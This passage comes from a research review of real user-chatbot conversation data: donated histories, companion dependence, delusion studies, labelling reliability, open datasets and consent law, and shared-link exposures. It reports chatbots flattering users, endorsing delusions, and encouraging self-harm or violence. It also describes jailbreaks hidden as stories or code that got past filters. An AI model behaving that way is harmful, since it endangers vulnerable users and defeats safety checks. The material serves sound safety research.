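*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added about 100 users each of Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Its collection covers 613 users and 171,264 conversations, but it includes the InVivoGPT donors, and 84% of the conversations are still from ChatGPT.

The team studied when chatbots search the web and found that ChatGPT searched less often for health questions than for travel questions. The researchers also sent 1,000 opening messages from the donated conversations to newer models. GPT-5.3 ran a web search for 14% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 83%. When the researchers turned searching off for the prompts that had triggered it, GPT's answers became less accurate, but Claude's accuracy score rose slightly. So users can't assume that a medical answer is more reliable because the chatbot searched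 the web.

Researchers can also get chat histories from a company that has already collected them, such as Measure Protocol, which pays people in the United States who choose to share their data. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, obtained de-identified ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 of its users, with more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. A team using this route doesn't have to build a donation tool, but must rely on what the company told its users.

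Wang and colleagues selected about 84,000 conversations on health or money and looked for signs that the user was struggling, such as asking the same thing again. People who wanted to learn about a subject or compare options struggled more than people who wanted a simple fact. Longer answers weren't always harder to follow. The method can't detect users who misread a dose without noticing, and they are in more danger than users who ask again.

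In winter 2026, 767 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada donated their ChatGPT histories to a project at the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers later asked them for their Prolific records too, received 425 and could use 408. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the times in the two sets of records to identify who had used ChatGPT to answer paid studies.

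ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of 712,930 submissions, but 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. When the team asked a separate group of Prolific workers directly, only 11% said they had ever used AI this way. This second group included people who rarely used ChatGPT, but about 63% of the group used it every week, so the difference between the groups probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An anonymous version of the question gave 14%, which suggests that embarrassment wasn't the main reason. Some people may have forgotten. Safety researchers who rely on surveys are likely to encounter the same underreporting.

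### Emotional dependence

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed chats with Replika and Character.AI, two services on which people talk to an AI friend, partner or fictional character. Of 303 adult users in an earlier survey, 167 agreed to donate their chats. The team excluded transcripts that were pure role-play and donors who sent only screenshots, which left 114 transcripts from 110 people, written between August 2023 and August 2025.

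The researchers assessed reliance on a chatbot separately from any harm that followed. They defined 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the AI or letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified, and 35 kinds of harm. They counted a harm only if the transcript connected it to the chatbot. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of transcripts, and at least one harm appeared in 10.5%.

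The first figure sounds worse than it is. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, and one example was a user who asked a chatbot about its life as a spy. Only five transcripts included a user saying they didn't need to talk to other people. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few transcripts, with five containing 61% of the messages that showed any of them.

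The 12 transcripts with harm are more informative than the percentages. After the chatbot encouraged one woman to see a therapist, she wrote that she was starting to hate herself and couldn't afford one. A test that checked only whether the chatbot recommended professional help would have passed the chatbot's reply. Another user felt guilty about not spending enough time with her AI partner, but she also told it that it had helped keep her alive. A transcript alone can't show whether that relationship did her more harm than good.

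Dependence usually develops over time, and most of these transcripts cover too short a period to show it. Only 63 donors supplied usable dates, and half of their histories spanned less than about two and a half hours. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which apparently uses the same donated collection, notes that the donations are also limited because users chose what to share. It combines them with a four-week experiment in which 110 people talked to a research chatbot every week. Researchers can see every conversation in such an experiment, but the participants know they are being watched.

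Researchers can also use transcripts to correct what people report about their relationships with AI companions. *RealCompanion* (2026) examines ten people's companion chats over a total of 430 days of use. The companion started the exchange on 217 of those days. A survey asking how often people turned to their companion would miss this. Who starts the exchange matters for dependence because a company can change how often its product messages first.

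All the donors whose ages these teams recorded were adults, which leaves out teenagers, a large group of users. According to US surveys that Nguyen and colleagues cite, 12% of teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 10% of adults.

### Delusions, suicidal thoughts and violence

Moore and colleagues looked for people who had already been harmed. From September 2025 to January 2026, they ran a survey in which people could describe what had happened and upload their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The team excluded logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions. That left 19 users and 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

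About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, and about half became absorbed in the idea that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots often encouraged these beliefs, and in 37.5% of their messages they described the user or the conversation as very important. One told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes worth billions. When users offered evidence against a delusion, the chatbots sometimes explained it away.

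The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message. Two researchers then read all the messages the model flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, the chatbots encouraged or assisted self-harm.

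The researchers also confirmed that 82 messages expressed violent thoughts, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of those cases. The figure for how often the chatbots encouraged violence is a third of cases in the paper's introduction and a chart, but 17% in the main text, possibly through confusion with the 16.7%.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. Romance may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be more likely to write romantic messages.

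All these percentages depend heavily on a few people. One log supplied 31% of the messages and three supplied 57%; the shortest contained 125 messages. The study also has no comparison group. Ordinary users might get nearly as much flattery without becoming deluded, and Moore and colleagues warn that their codes don't distinguish delusional conversations from others. They have published their coding tool, so another team could run it on ordinary chat histories. That would be one of the most useful next steps because it could show which chatbot behaviours are unusually common in the harmful cases.

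#### Whether the chatbots led or followed

A chatbot that repeats a user's delusion may be making it worse, or may be echoing something that would have developed anyway. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities using the logs of the same 19 people. A model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

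The team then estimated how earlier messages affect the next one. For a user's message, the log-odds of endorsing a delusion (the odds on a logarithmic scale) are

α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is the user's baseline, and z₁ and z₂ are the accumulated effects of earlier delusional messages from the chatbot and the user, respectively. Each message adds to its sender's total, and its effect then fades at a constant rate. The β values measure how strongly each total counts. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages.

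| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user, the model fitted the logs much less well. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but larger after about two turns. The effect of chatbots' earlier replies on their later ones was the largest overall, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion. If that is right, developers might achieve a lot by making chatbots better at abandoning their earlier claims.

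Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause and effect. The method tests whether one side's messages help predict the other's, and a third factor could influence both. For example, if a user spends an evening on a theory about secret messages, both sides will produce more delusional statements while the topic lasts. The labelling may add to the problem, because the labelling model's input included the three messages before the one being labelled, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to label the user's next message as delusional.

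An experiment that deliberately encouraged people's delusions would be unethical. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar users before and after a company changes its model, if they had enough chat histories with dates and model names.

### How reliable the labels are

No team can read hundreds of thousands of messages, so nearly every team used a language model to label them and had people check a sample. Even Ammari and colleagues, who studied only 10,536 messages from 36 students recruited with campus flyers, labelled most of them this way. Several teams report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 if two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Nguyen and colleagues had three to five people code each transcript and measured their agreement with a similar statistic called alpha.

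| Study | Who applied the labels | Result of the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% to 83% correct, depending on the label |
| Dash and colleagues | GPT-4o | Agreed with people on 74% of personal-data labels; people agreed with each other on 88% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kappa 0.76 for whether ChatGPT helped with a submission |
| Ammari and colleagues | GPT-4o, after people had coded a sample | Kappa 0.75 to 0.91 |
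| Nguyen and colleagues | People | Median alpha 0.76 |
| Moore and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Kappa 0.57; 0.61 between people |
| Mehta and colleagues | A language model | For users' delusional messages, 67% of flags were correct and the model found 80% of cases |

Delusions and related behaviour have the lowest scores, partly because people also disagree about them. Someone who writes that her chatbot has a soul may be deluded, joking or writing a story.

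In Moore and colleagues' 280 checks on randomly chosen messages, the model found the behaviour in question 49 times, while a majority of the human readers found it 25 times. Across all 28 codes together, the published rates may therefore be almost twice as high as human readers would have given. The check is too small to correct any single figure, such as the 15.5% of user messages that showed delusional thinking. The researchers read every message the model flagged as suicidal or violent, and rejected 12 of the 81 suicidal flags and 51 of the 133 violent ones, so those counts don't include the model's false positives. They could still be too low, since nobody read all the messages that the model didn't flag.

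### Why general samples miss rare harms

Suppose one chatbot user in 1,000 shows a severe pattern, such as a delusion that lasts for months. If a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, about 800,000 of its users would show such a pattern. A random sample of a few hundred users could easily include none of them.

If the share of affected users is p, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one user in 1,000 is affected, the chance for a random sample of 767 people, the number of Pennsylvania donors, is 0.999⁷⁶⁷, or about 46%.

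| Collection | Users | Expected number affected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Amani and colleagues | 613 | 0.6 | 54% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 767 | 0.8 | 46% |
| Zaman and Hoque | 1,252 | 1.3 | 29% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,626 | 2.6 | 7% |

A team would need about 3,000 users for a 95% chance of finding even one case, and far more to measure the rate. Combining all these collections, counting the InVivoGPT donors once, would give about 5,260 users and perhaps five cases. With five cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 3,200 to one in 450. Researchers would need roughly 100 cases, and so 100,000 donors, to reduce the margin of error to about a fifth of the rate.

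Imperfect labels make this harder. Suppose a model catches every real case but wrongly flags 1% of the other users. If one person among 1,252 were a real case, the model would flag that person and about 13 others. Someone would have to read all 14 histories to find the real case.

Recruiting people who report harm lets researchers study rare cases with a small sample. Moore and colleagues collected thousands of delusional messages from 19 users. If one in 1,000 users were affected, a general sample would need about 19,000 users to include that many cases. But the study can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many users the 19 were drawn from.

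The two designs work best together because researchers can use the harmful cases to learn what a crisis looks like and the general histories to see how often the warning signs appear in people who are fine. Only a provider could search enough accounts to estimate how many users are affected, and some have done so.

### Who and what is missing

The calculation above treats donors as a random sample, which they aren't. Of the 2,884 people who met the entry conditions at Pennsylvania, 767 (27%) completed the study and donated. If people with a severe pattern were half as likely to donate as everyone else, the chance that the 767 included none of them would rise from 46% to 68%.

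Sehgal and colleagues checked for selection when they asked the 767 donors for their Prolific records. Those who shared the records had used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't, with a median of about one conversation every four days in both groups. This is reassuring about the second request, but it isn't evidence about the more than 2,000 people who hadn't donated conversations. People who use ChatGPT equally often may also have very different things to hide.

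Paid panels reach only some users. In the collection from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 77% of the users were under 35 and only nine were 55 or older. InVivoGPT's minimum of 100 conversations excludes anyone who quit after a terrible experience in their first week. People in the worst situations are unlikely to be doing paid surveys. One of the 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The team could include such a case only because it also accepted logs from relatives and other contacts.

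Panel members' chat histories may also contain other people's words. Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of the submissions in which workers used ChatGPT for a paid study involved help with a subjective answer, such as an opinion or a preference. If a worker pastes in a questionnaire item about feeling hopeless, a model could easily label it as a personal disclosure. Teams that recruit through panels should check for pasted survey questions before counting mental health disclosures.

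Even a willing donor may provide an incomplete record. Someone ashamed of a conversation may have deleted it before hearing about the study, in which case the export probably won't include it. The donor may also have had the worst conversations with a different chatbot, since 76.5% of the 408 workers used another one more than once a month.

Researchers discard some of the donated material. When a user edits a message or asks for a new answer, ChatGPT's export stores the conversation as a tree with several branches. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, normally the one that was current when the user exported the data. This is sensible for following a long conversation, but a researcher who studies misuse should keep the other branches too, because they show what a user tried after the chatbot refused.

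### Checking results without the conversations

Other scientists can rarely see the conversations behind these findings. Amani and colleagues published their code with invented sample data. Mehta and colleagues plan to release each message's label but not its text, so others will be able to rerun the statistics but not judge whether a message was really delusional. Withholding the conversations protects donors, but readers have to trust the labels, which are the weakest part of several of these studies.

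A second team can sometimes confirm a result by collecting new chat histories, as happened with the memory notes. That is much harder in research on delusions, because few people have such logs and fewer will share them twice. Studies may also look more independent than they are. Mehta et al. and Moore et al. studied the same 19 people, so their agreement doesn't show that other users would be similar.

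Karnam and colleagues don't share the InVivoGPT histories with third parties, and they will delete them within three years of finishing the project. Until then, they could run the published coding tool for delusions on the histories and release only the totals, so no donor's messages would have to leave the server. The totals would provide the comparison with ordinary users that the study of the 19 lacks.

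## Conversation datasets released for research

Donated histories usually stay with the team that collected them. Most large open datasets come from research groups that run free chatbot sites, so these groups don't have to ask OpenAI or another provider for logs. Visitors agree to terms that let the group record and publish their conversations.

### WildChat

The conversations in WildChat come from two chatbots that Ai2, a non-profit research institute, put on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to have their conversations collected. By the end of April 2024, the two chatbots had recorded just over a million conversations.

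Each WildChat conversation comes with the time, the model, the user's country and state, technical details from the user's browser, and a hashed IP address, which is a code calculated from the user's internet address. The same address always gives the same code, so researchers can guess which conversations came from one person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses WildChat to study how users form habits, and notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M, the other big dataset, has too little metadata for such work.

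Hashing may protect people less than it seems to. There are only about 4.3 billion IP addresses of the older, still common type, so someone who knew the exact method could hash them all and look up a match, unless the creators had added a secret value first. Even with a secret value, the hash links a person's conversations, so the data are pseudonymised at best. The creators also masked names, phone numbers and similar details with software, including Presidio, the Microsoft tool that missed a lot in *RAT-Bench*.

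A later release runs to July 2025. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that it contains 3.2 million conversations in 76 languages from 1.8 million users. The release is called WildChat-4.8M, but the open version apparently leaves out conversations that automatic filters flagged as toxic, which researchers have to request separately. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* that the licence is ODC-By, which lets anyone use the data for any purpose if they credit the source.

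### LMSYS-Chat-1M and the Arena releases

LMSYS, a group based mostly at American universities, ran a site where visitors could chat with one of 25 models or compare two side by side in its Chatbot Arena. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million of the site's conversations, held between April and August 2023. Visitors didn't register, but they had to accept terms of use, and the researchers treated that acceptance as consent to publication.

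The published records contain the text, the model's name, the language and the results of OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks messages for harmful content, but no IP addresses or locations. Leaving these out protects users better than WildChat does, but it also means nobody can use the data to follow one person across conversations. The team tried to remove conversations with identifying details and kept unsafe ones for safety research. Downloaders must accept a licence that forbids them to identify people or pass on the data, and lets the maintainers demand its deletion.

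LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in July 2023, with users' votes on which model answered better. Chatbot Arena later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. LMArena (2025) released another 140,000 conversations with votes, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. *VisionArena* adds 230,000 conversations with models that can interpret images. Text redaction tools won't find a face or a house number in a photo, so datasets with images need separate checks. A more recent Arena release contains the history of its leaderboards but no conversations.

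| Dataset | Period | Conversations | Languages | Data that link or locate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first full version | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1.04 million | Many | Hashed IP address, country, state |
| WildChat-4.8M, open version | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3.2 million | 76 | Hashed IP address, country, state |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1 million | 154 | None |
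| Arena 140K | April to July 2025 | 140,000 | Over 100 | A code for each session |

None of these datasets includes conversations from 2026. A researcher who wants to know how people talk to current models has to look elsewhere.

### Harmful requests and the filters that miss them

OpenAI's filter flagged 54,427 of the LMSYS conversations, or about 5%. It flagged 62% of these as sexual, 39% as harassment, 17% as violence and 7% as hate, with some conversations in several categories. It flagged only 863 for self-harm. That category covers text that promotes or depicts self-harm, so the count is a poor measure of how many users were in distress.

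The true share of harmful conversations was probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many that the filter had missed. People had presented violent or hateful requests as a story to continue, an unfinished sentence or code. To compare moderation tools, Zheng and colleagues built a test from 110 hand-labelled messages, mostly toxic ones that an earlier version of the filter had missed. They scored each tool with F1, which counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect result.

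OpenAI's updated filter scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. Vicuna, a small open model, scored 0.35 at first and 0.65 after the team trained it on messages from the dataset. Llama 2 scored zero because it refused to do the task. The test was unfair to OpenAI's filter because the researchers had picked messages that its predecessor got wrong. It still showed that a university team could use real conversations to build a moderation tool about as good as the best commercial model of the time.

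*ToxicChat* (2023) is a public test for moderation tools, based on a random sample of chats on LMSYS's site from April 2023 that four researchers labeled. It covers only English and only the first exchange of each conversation, so a filter could do well on it and still miss a user who builds up to a harmful request.

### Real attempts to get around safety rules

A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the filter flagged anything the user wrote, and as a success if it flagged anything the model wrote. This definition is loose, because it would include a plain request for an erotic story. They also chose 50 attempts from the logs and sent them all to each of several models.

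| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Successes | Success rate on the same 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 13,463 | 66% (a later version) |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 2,112 | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 94 | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 109 | 34% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 18 | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 29,971 | 831 | 53 | 16% |

The counts from the logs don't show which model was safest, because users sent different requests to different models. The last column is a fairer comparison. But with only 50 attempts, the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 is eight conversations, and chance could explain much of it.

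All these models are now obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest. A team can still use the method by sending the same messages to a new model. But developers may have trained newer models on these public datasets, in which case a model could do well on the old jailbreaks and still fail on new ones.

### What newer studies have added

More recent studies have looked beyond the filter's categories. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) searched 100,000 English WildChat conversations for failures that users didn't notice. It left out jailbreak attempts and explicit requests, so it concerns ordinary use.

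*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched 777,453 English LMSYS conversations for hostility towards the chatbot. It points out that these were test sessions, in which people often began with provocative or explicit prompts. Using them to estimate how often ordinary users abuse chatbots would probably give a figure that is much too high.

Researchers also use the datasets to study privacy. *Trust No Bot* (2024), which helped start this research, examined personal disclosures in WildChat and other real conversations. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) searched the opening messages of 20,000 conversations from WildChat and 20,000 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. After removing sexual and non-English messages, they had 166 in which people disclosed something about themselves. Some of these contained no name, email address or other detail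 that a standard redaction tool looks for.

Li and colleagues estimated how many people fit a description by multiplying a population by the share with each trait. For example, a user might say she is a nurse in a city of a million people and is expecting twins. If 1% of residents are nurses and one nurse in 2,000 is expecting twins, the number of matches is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0005 = 5. Anyone who knew one more fact about her could probably identify her. The team's estimates are rough because they are based on a language model's knowledge of population statistics rather than census data.

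The 166 messages don't show that disclosure is rare. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.2 million user messages, apparently from the same donated histories that Zaman and Hoque studied. It checked whole histories for 20 kinds of disclosure, while Li and colleagues looked only at opening messages. People may also reveal less on a site that has told them it will publish what they write.

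### Who used the free sites, and how

Zheng and colleagues say most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Ai2 describes WildChat's users as mainly developers and others connected to the IT industry. Hicke and Tomlinson could test how much the mix of users matters, because Tomlinson works at Microsoft and they had access to the conversations of about 12,000 users of its Bing Copilot.

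Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot, programming 14.5% and 5.1%, and travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Even people who used WildChat for only a few days resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Copilot's users aren't typical of all chatbot users either, but the differences are large enough to matter.

The newest part of WildChat is also the least natural. From about September 2024, it contains huge bursts of prompts with the same template, for tasks such as translation. These probably came from programs that used the free chatbot to process text cheaply. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything after August 2024 from their main analysis.

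Following individuals is difficult too. After removing addresses that many people seemed to share, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million hashed addresses, about 1.4 per address. Someone who switches from home internet to a phone connection gets a new hashed address, and two people in one household may share one. The donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, by comparison, averaged more than 450 conversations each.

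Most of the conversations are also short. LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 2.0 turns, and the open version of WildChat-4.8M averages about 1.6. In Arena's battles, a new pair of models answers after every vote, with the winning reply as context, so one long conversation can contain replies from many models. This makes Arena's data poorly suited to studying how a chatbot and its user reinforce each other's beliefs.

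When WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were collected, the free sites had no accounts, so they had no memory of earlier conversations. Their models also lacked what a company adds to its own product. Ai2 noticed that GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3 on Ai2's site but gave the right version in ChatGPT, perhaps because of hidden instructions there. A dangerous reply in WildChat is therefore good evidence about the model but weaker evidence about ChatGPT.

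The unusual users are partly an advantage for research on misuse. Ai2 warns that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration. A site like this may be one of the few places where outsiders can see what people who misuse chatbots type. Researchers can use the data to study what these people try, but not to estimate how common they are.

### Whether accepting terms is valid consent

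Under the GDPR, consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. If a request for consent is part of a longer document, people must be able to tell it apart from the rest. Accepting the LMSYS terms in 2023 may have satisfied an American ethics board, but it probably fell short of this standard, because visitors had to accept the terms as a whole or leave.

Arena's current terms would be an even weaker form of consent. Under its *Terms of Use Agreement*, people accept the terms merely by browsing the site and give Arena a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to their content. Browsing isn't a clear act of agreement to the use of personal data, and the GDPR requires that people be able to withdraw consent.

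Arena, however, names itself as the controller in its *Privacy Policy* and bases its research on legitimate interest, relying on consent only where the law requires it. This is more realistic than relying mainly on consent. Arena tells users that it may publish their conversations and advises them to leave out anything private, so they have less reason to be surprised than users of an ordinary chatbot. It would still have to show why it needs to publish full conversations instead of letting researchers analyse them in a secure environment.

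WildChat's opt-in is much closer to real consent. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) cites it as an ethical basis for using the data, since users "affirmatively opted into anonymous research-data collection". But the ODC-By licence allows any use, including commercial uses unrelated to research, which those users didn't necessarily agree to.

Whether users agreed freely is also debatable, because they couldn't use the free chatbot without sharing their conversations. In Ai2's favour, collecting conversations was the purpose of the service, and anyone who objected could use ChatGPT directly. However, European regulators have generally rejected the argument that consent is free because people can go to a competitor. Offering a version of the chatbot that didn't publish conversations would have made the choice freer, but many users would presumably have picked it,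 leaving fewer conversations to publish.

#### Sensitive data and other people

Arena also needs an Article 9 exception for sensitive data. It asks European users not to enter sensitive information, but under its policy, those who do "must consent" to its use. This is unlikely to count as explicit consent, because the policy treats typing a message as agreement.

WildChat's opt-in might count as consent if the site told users plainly that their messages could reveal such things. Even then, users agreed before they knew what they would write. A site could solve much of this problem by showing each user the finished conversation and asking whether to publish it. It could also warn users if the text seemed to mention an illness or another person.

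Arena's terms also forbid users to write about identifiable people without their permission. If Marta had asked about her brother Paul on Arena, she would have broken this rule, but Paul would have kept all his rights, and Arena would still have published his diagnosis without a clear exception under Article 9. Such a rule can reduce the number of these cases, but the publisher has to find and remove the rest.

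### The case for publishing anyway

Zheng and colleagues argue that open datasets are needed because companies hold back their logs for competitive reasons, and without open data only those companies could study how people use chatbots. Arena says in its *FAQ* that others also need the conversations to check its rankings, and that it de-identifies everything it shares. Hundreds of thousands of test questions and coding problems pose little risk to anyone.

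The protections work less well for personal messages, many of which remain after filtering. The extra restrictions on WildChat appear to depend on toxicity, so a polite message about someone's HIV treatment would stay in the open version, while a crude joke would go into the restricted one. Sorting conversations by privacy risk would protect people better.

Arena's FAQ also says that it doesn't release full conversation logs, for privacy reasons. Yet LMArena describes the 2025 dataset as containing the full conversation behind every vote. The company may have changed its policy since releasing the dataset, or it may mean that it doesn't release every conversation. Either way, users who read the FAQ could easily underestimate how much the company has already published.

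### Withdrawing after thousands of downloads

Someone who changes their mind can ask the publisher to delete a conversation, but the publisher first has to find it. A WildChat user whose IP address hasn't changed could supply it, and the maintainers could hash it to find every conversation that came from that address. An LMSYS-Chat-1M user would have to quote some of the text.

Deleting a conversation from a published dataset doesn't delete the copies that others have downloaded. If a controller has published personal data that it must erase, Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the erasure request. Under its policy, Arena offers deletion to European users but disclaims responsibility for copies that others have made. Arena can't recover those copies, but it could publish a list of the codes of removed conversations so that researchers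 could delete the same records.

By then, parts of a conversation may also be in other datasets. *Developer-LLM Conversations* turned WildChat's programming conversations into a dataset called CodeChat, and Li and colleagues made another dataset from their 166 messages. Ai2 used WildChat to train a chatbot that imitates both sides of a conversation. *WildVis* (2024) lets people search WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M without downloading them, and an early version had over 18,000 visits in two months.

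Gated access makes it easier to withdraw conversations, because the maintainers know who has the data. *sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection of conversations from public links, requires downloaders to delete any conversation the maintainers report as removed. The LMSYS licence gives that dataset's maintainers a similar power. WildChat's ODC-By licence contains no such duty, so its maintainers can only ask downloaders to delete a conversation.

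### What a downloader has to do

A university that downloads one of these datasets for its own study becomes a controller, and it can't simply rely on the users' consent. Consent has to be informed, which includes knowing who will use the data, and WildChat's users didn't know about most of the teams that now study their conversations.

The university therefore needs its own legal basis and its own exception for sensitive data, just as it would for logs from a provider. It also has to consider whether the source was lawful. A flaw in the original consent probably doesn't rule out every later study, but it is a reason for the university to keep its use narrow and record why the dataset seemed acceptable.

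For a team in the EU, a sensible routine would be to:

- download only the fields it needs, and drop hashed addresses and locations unless it studies individual users
- publish a notice about the study, since it can't contact the users
- keep the files on a secure server and ban attempts to identify anyone
- sign a data-processing agreement before sending messages to a commercial model for labelling
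- record which version it used, and check for removals before each new analysis

The team should also avoid republishing the text. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) used WildChat, LMSYS conversations and a collection of shared links. It released labels and statistics without the messages, apart from two de-identified examples, and refers readers to the original datasets for the rest. Other researchers can check the results, and anyone who downloads a dataset after its publisher removes a conversation won't receive that conversation.

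## Conversations made public through shared links

Users of ChatGPT, Grok or Claude can make a conversation public by creating a link to it. Many have done so without realising how public it would be, whereas visitors to WildChat's site agreed to publication before they typed anything. Researchers and journalists have built several collections from shared links.

### How a private chat becomes public

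When a user presses the share button, the company puts a copy of the conversation on a web page whose address is practically impossible to guess. Anthropic describes the page for a Claude chat as a snapshot. The snapshot leaves out attached files, and later messages stay private unless the user updates it. Anyone with the link can open the page, even without an account.

ChatGPT's links work much the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* warns that recipients can pass a link on and that links don't expire. If a recipient replies to the shared chat, ChatGPT saves a copy in the recipient's own history, and that copy remains even if the first user deletes the link.

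If someone posts a shared link on a public page, search engines can find it and an archive may save the conversation. The company can ask search engines not to list the conversation's page by adding a "noindex" instruction to it. It can also use a robots.txt file to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. *Google Adds Indexing Advice For Shareable Pages To Spam Guide* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google now recommends one or the other for pages made for sharing. However, an address blocked only by robots.txt can still appear in search results.

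### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, OpenAI added a checkbox to ChatGPT's sharing window. Its label was "Make this chat discoverable", and the text below read "Allows it to be shown in web searches" (Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*). The box was unticked by default.

That summer, the magazine Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations on Google. OpenAI removed the checkbox within days and began working with search engines to remove the pages. Its security chief said the feature had given people too many chances to share things by accident (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

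Copies of more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations were still in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. The Archive said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude them, but OpenAI hadn't made one. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* gives a higher total because it includes other chatbots.

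A larger exposure in August 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reported nearly 300,000 conversations on Google, and Forbes reported more than 370,000. Pressing Grok's share button published the link on Grok's website, where search engines could find it. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, notes that Grok, unlike ChatGPT, gave no warning. Two users Forbes contacted hadn't known their chats were public. xAI didn't immediately answer Nolan's questions and doesn't appear to have publicly explained what it changed.

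Shared Claude chats turned up in Google search results in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports at least 200, some with CVs or health details. Anthropic said that it did not give search engines a list of shared chats and that a link could be found only if users shared it. Google replied that site owners decide which pages search engines may list. Horne's *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (2026) quotes both statements. Both could be true, because search engines can find a link that a user posts, and the site can still ask them not to list the page. Anthropic now puts a noindex instruction on every shared page.

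### What researchers have built from the links

ShareGPT, a browser extension from late 2022, let people publish ChatGPT conversations before OpenAI offered its own sharing links. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the ShareGPT collection with 94,145 conversations in 41 languages. LMSYS used ShareGPT conversations to train its Vicuna model. The collection is now mainly of historical interest because its conversations are with early versions of ChatGPT.

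To build the ShareChat dataset, Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for addresses matching the pattern of a shared link, such as those beginning "chatgpt.com/share/". They then used an automated browser to open each page and copy the conversation, along with any sources or visible reasoning. They collected 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025, with an average of 4.6 turns. About 72% came from ChatGPT, and the rest came from Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude (946 conversations).

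The team ran OpenAI's moderation filter on the messages and compared the results with published figures for two older datasets:

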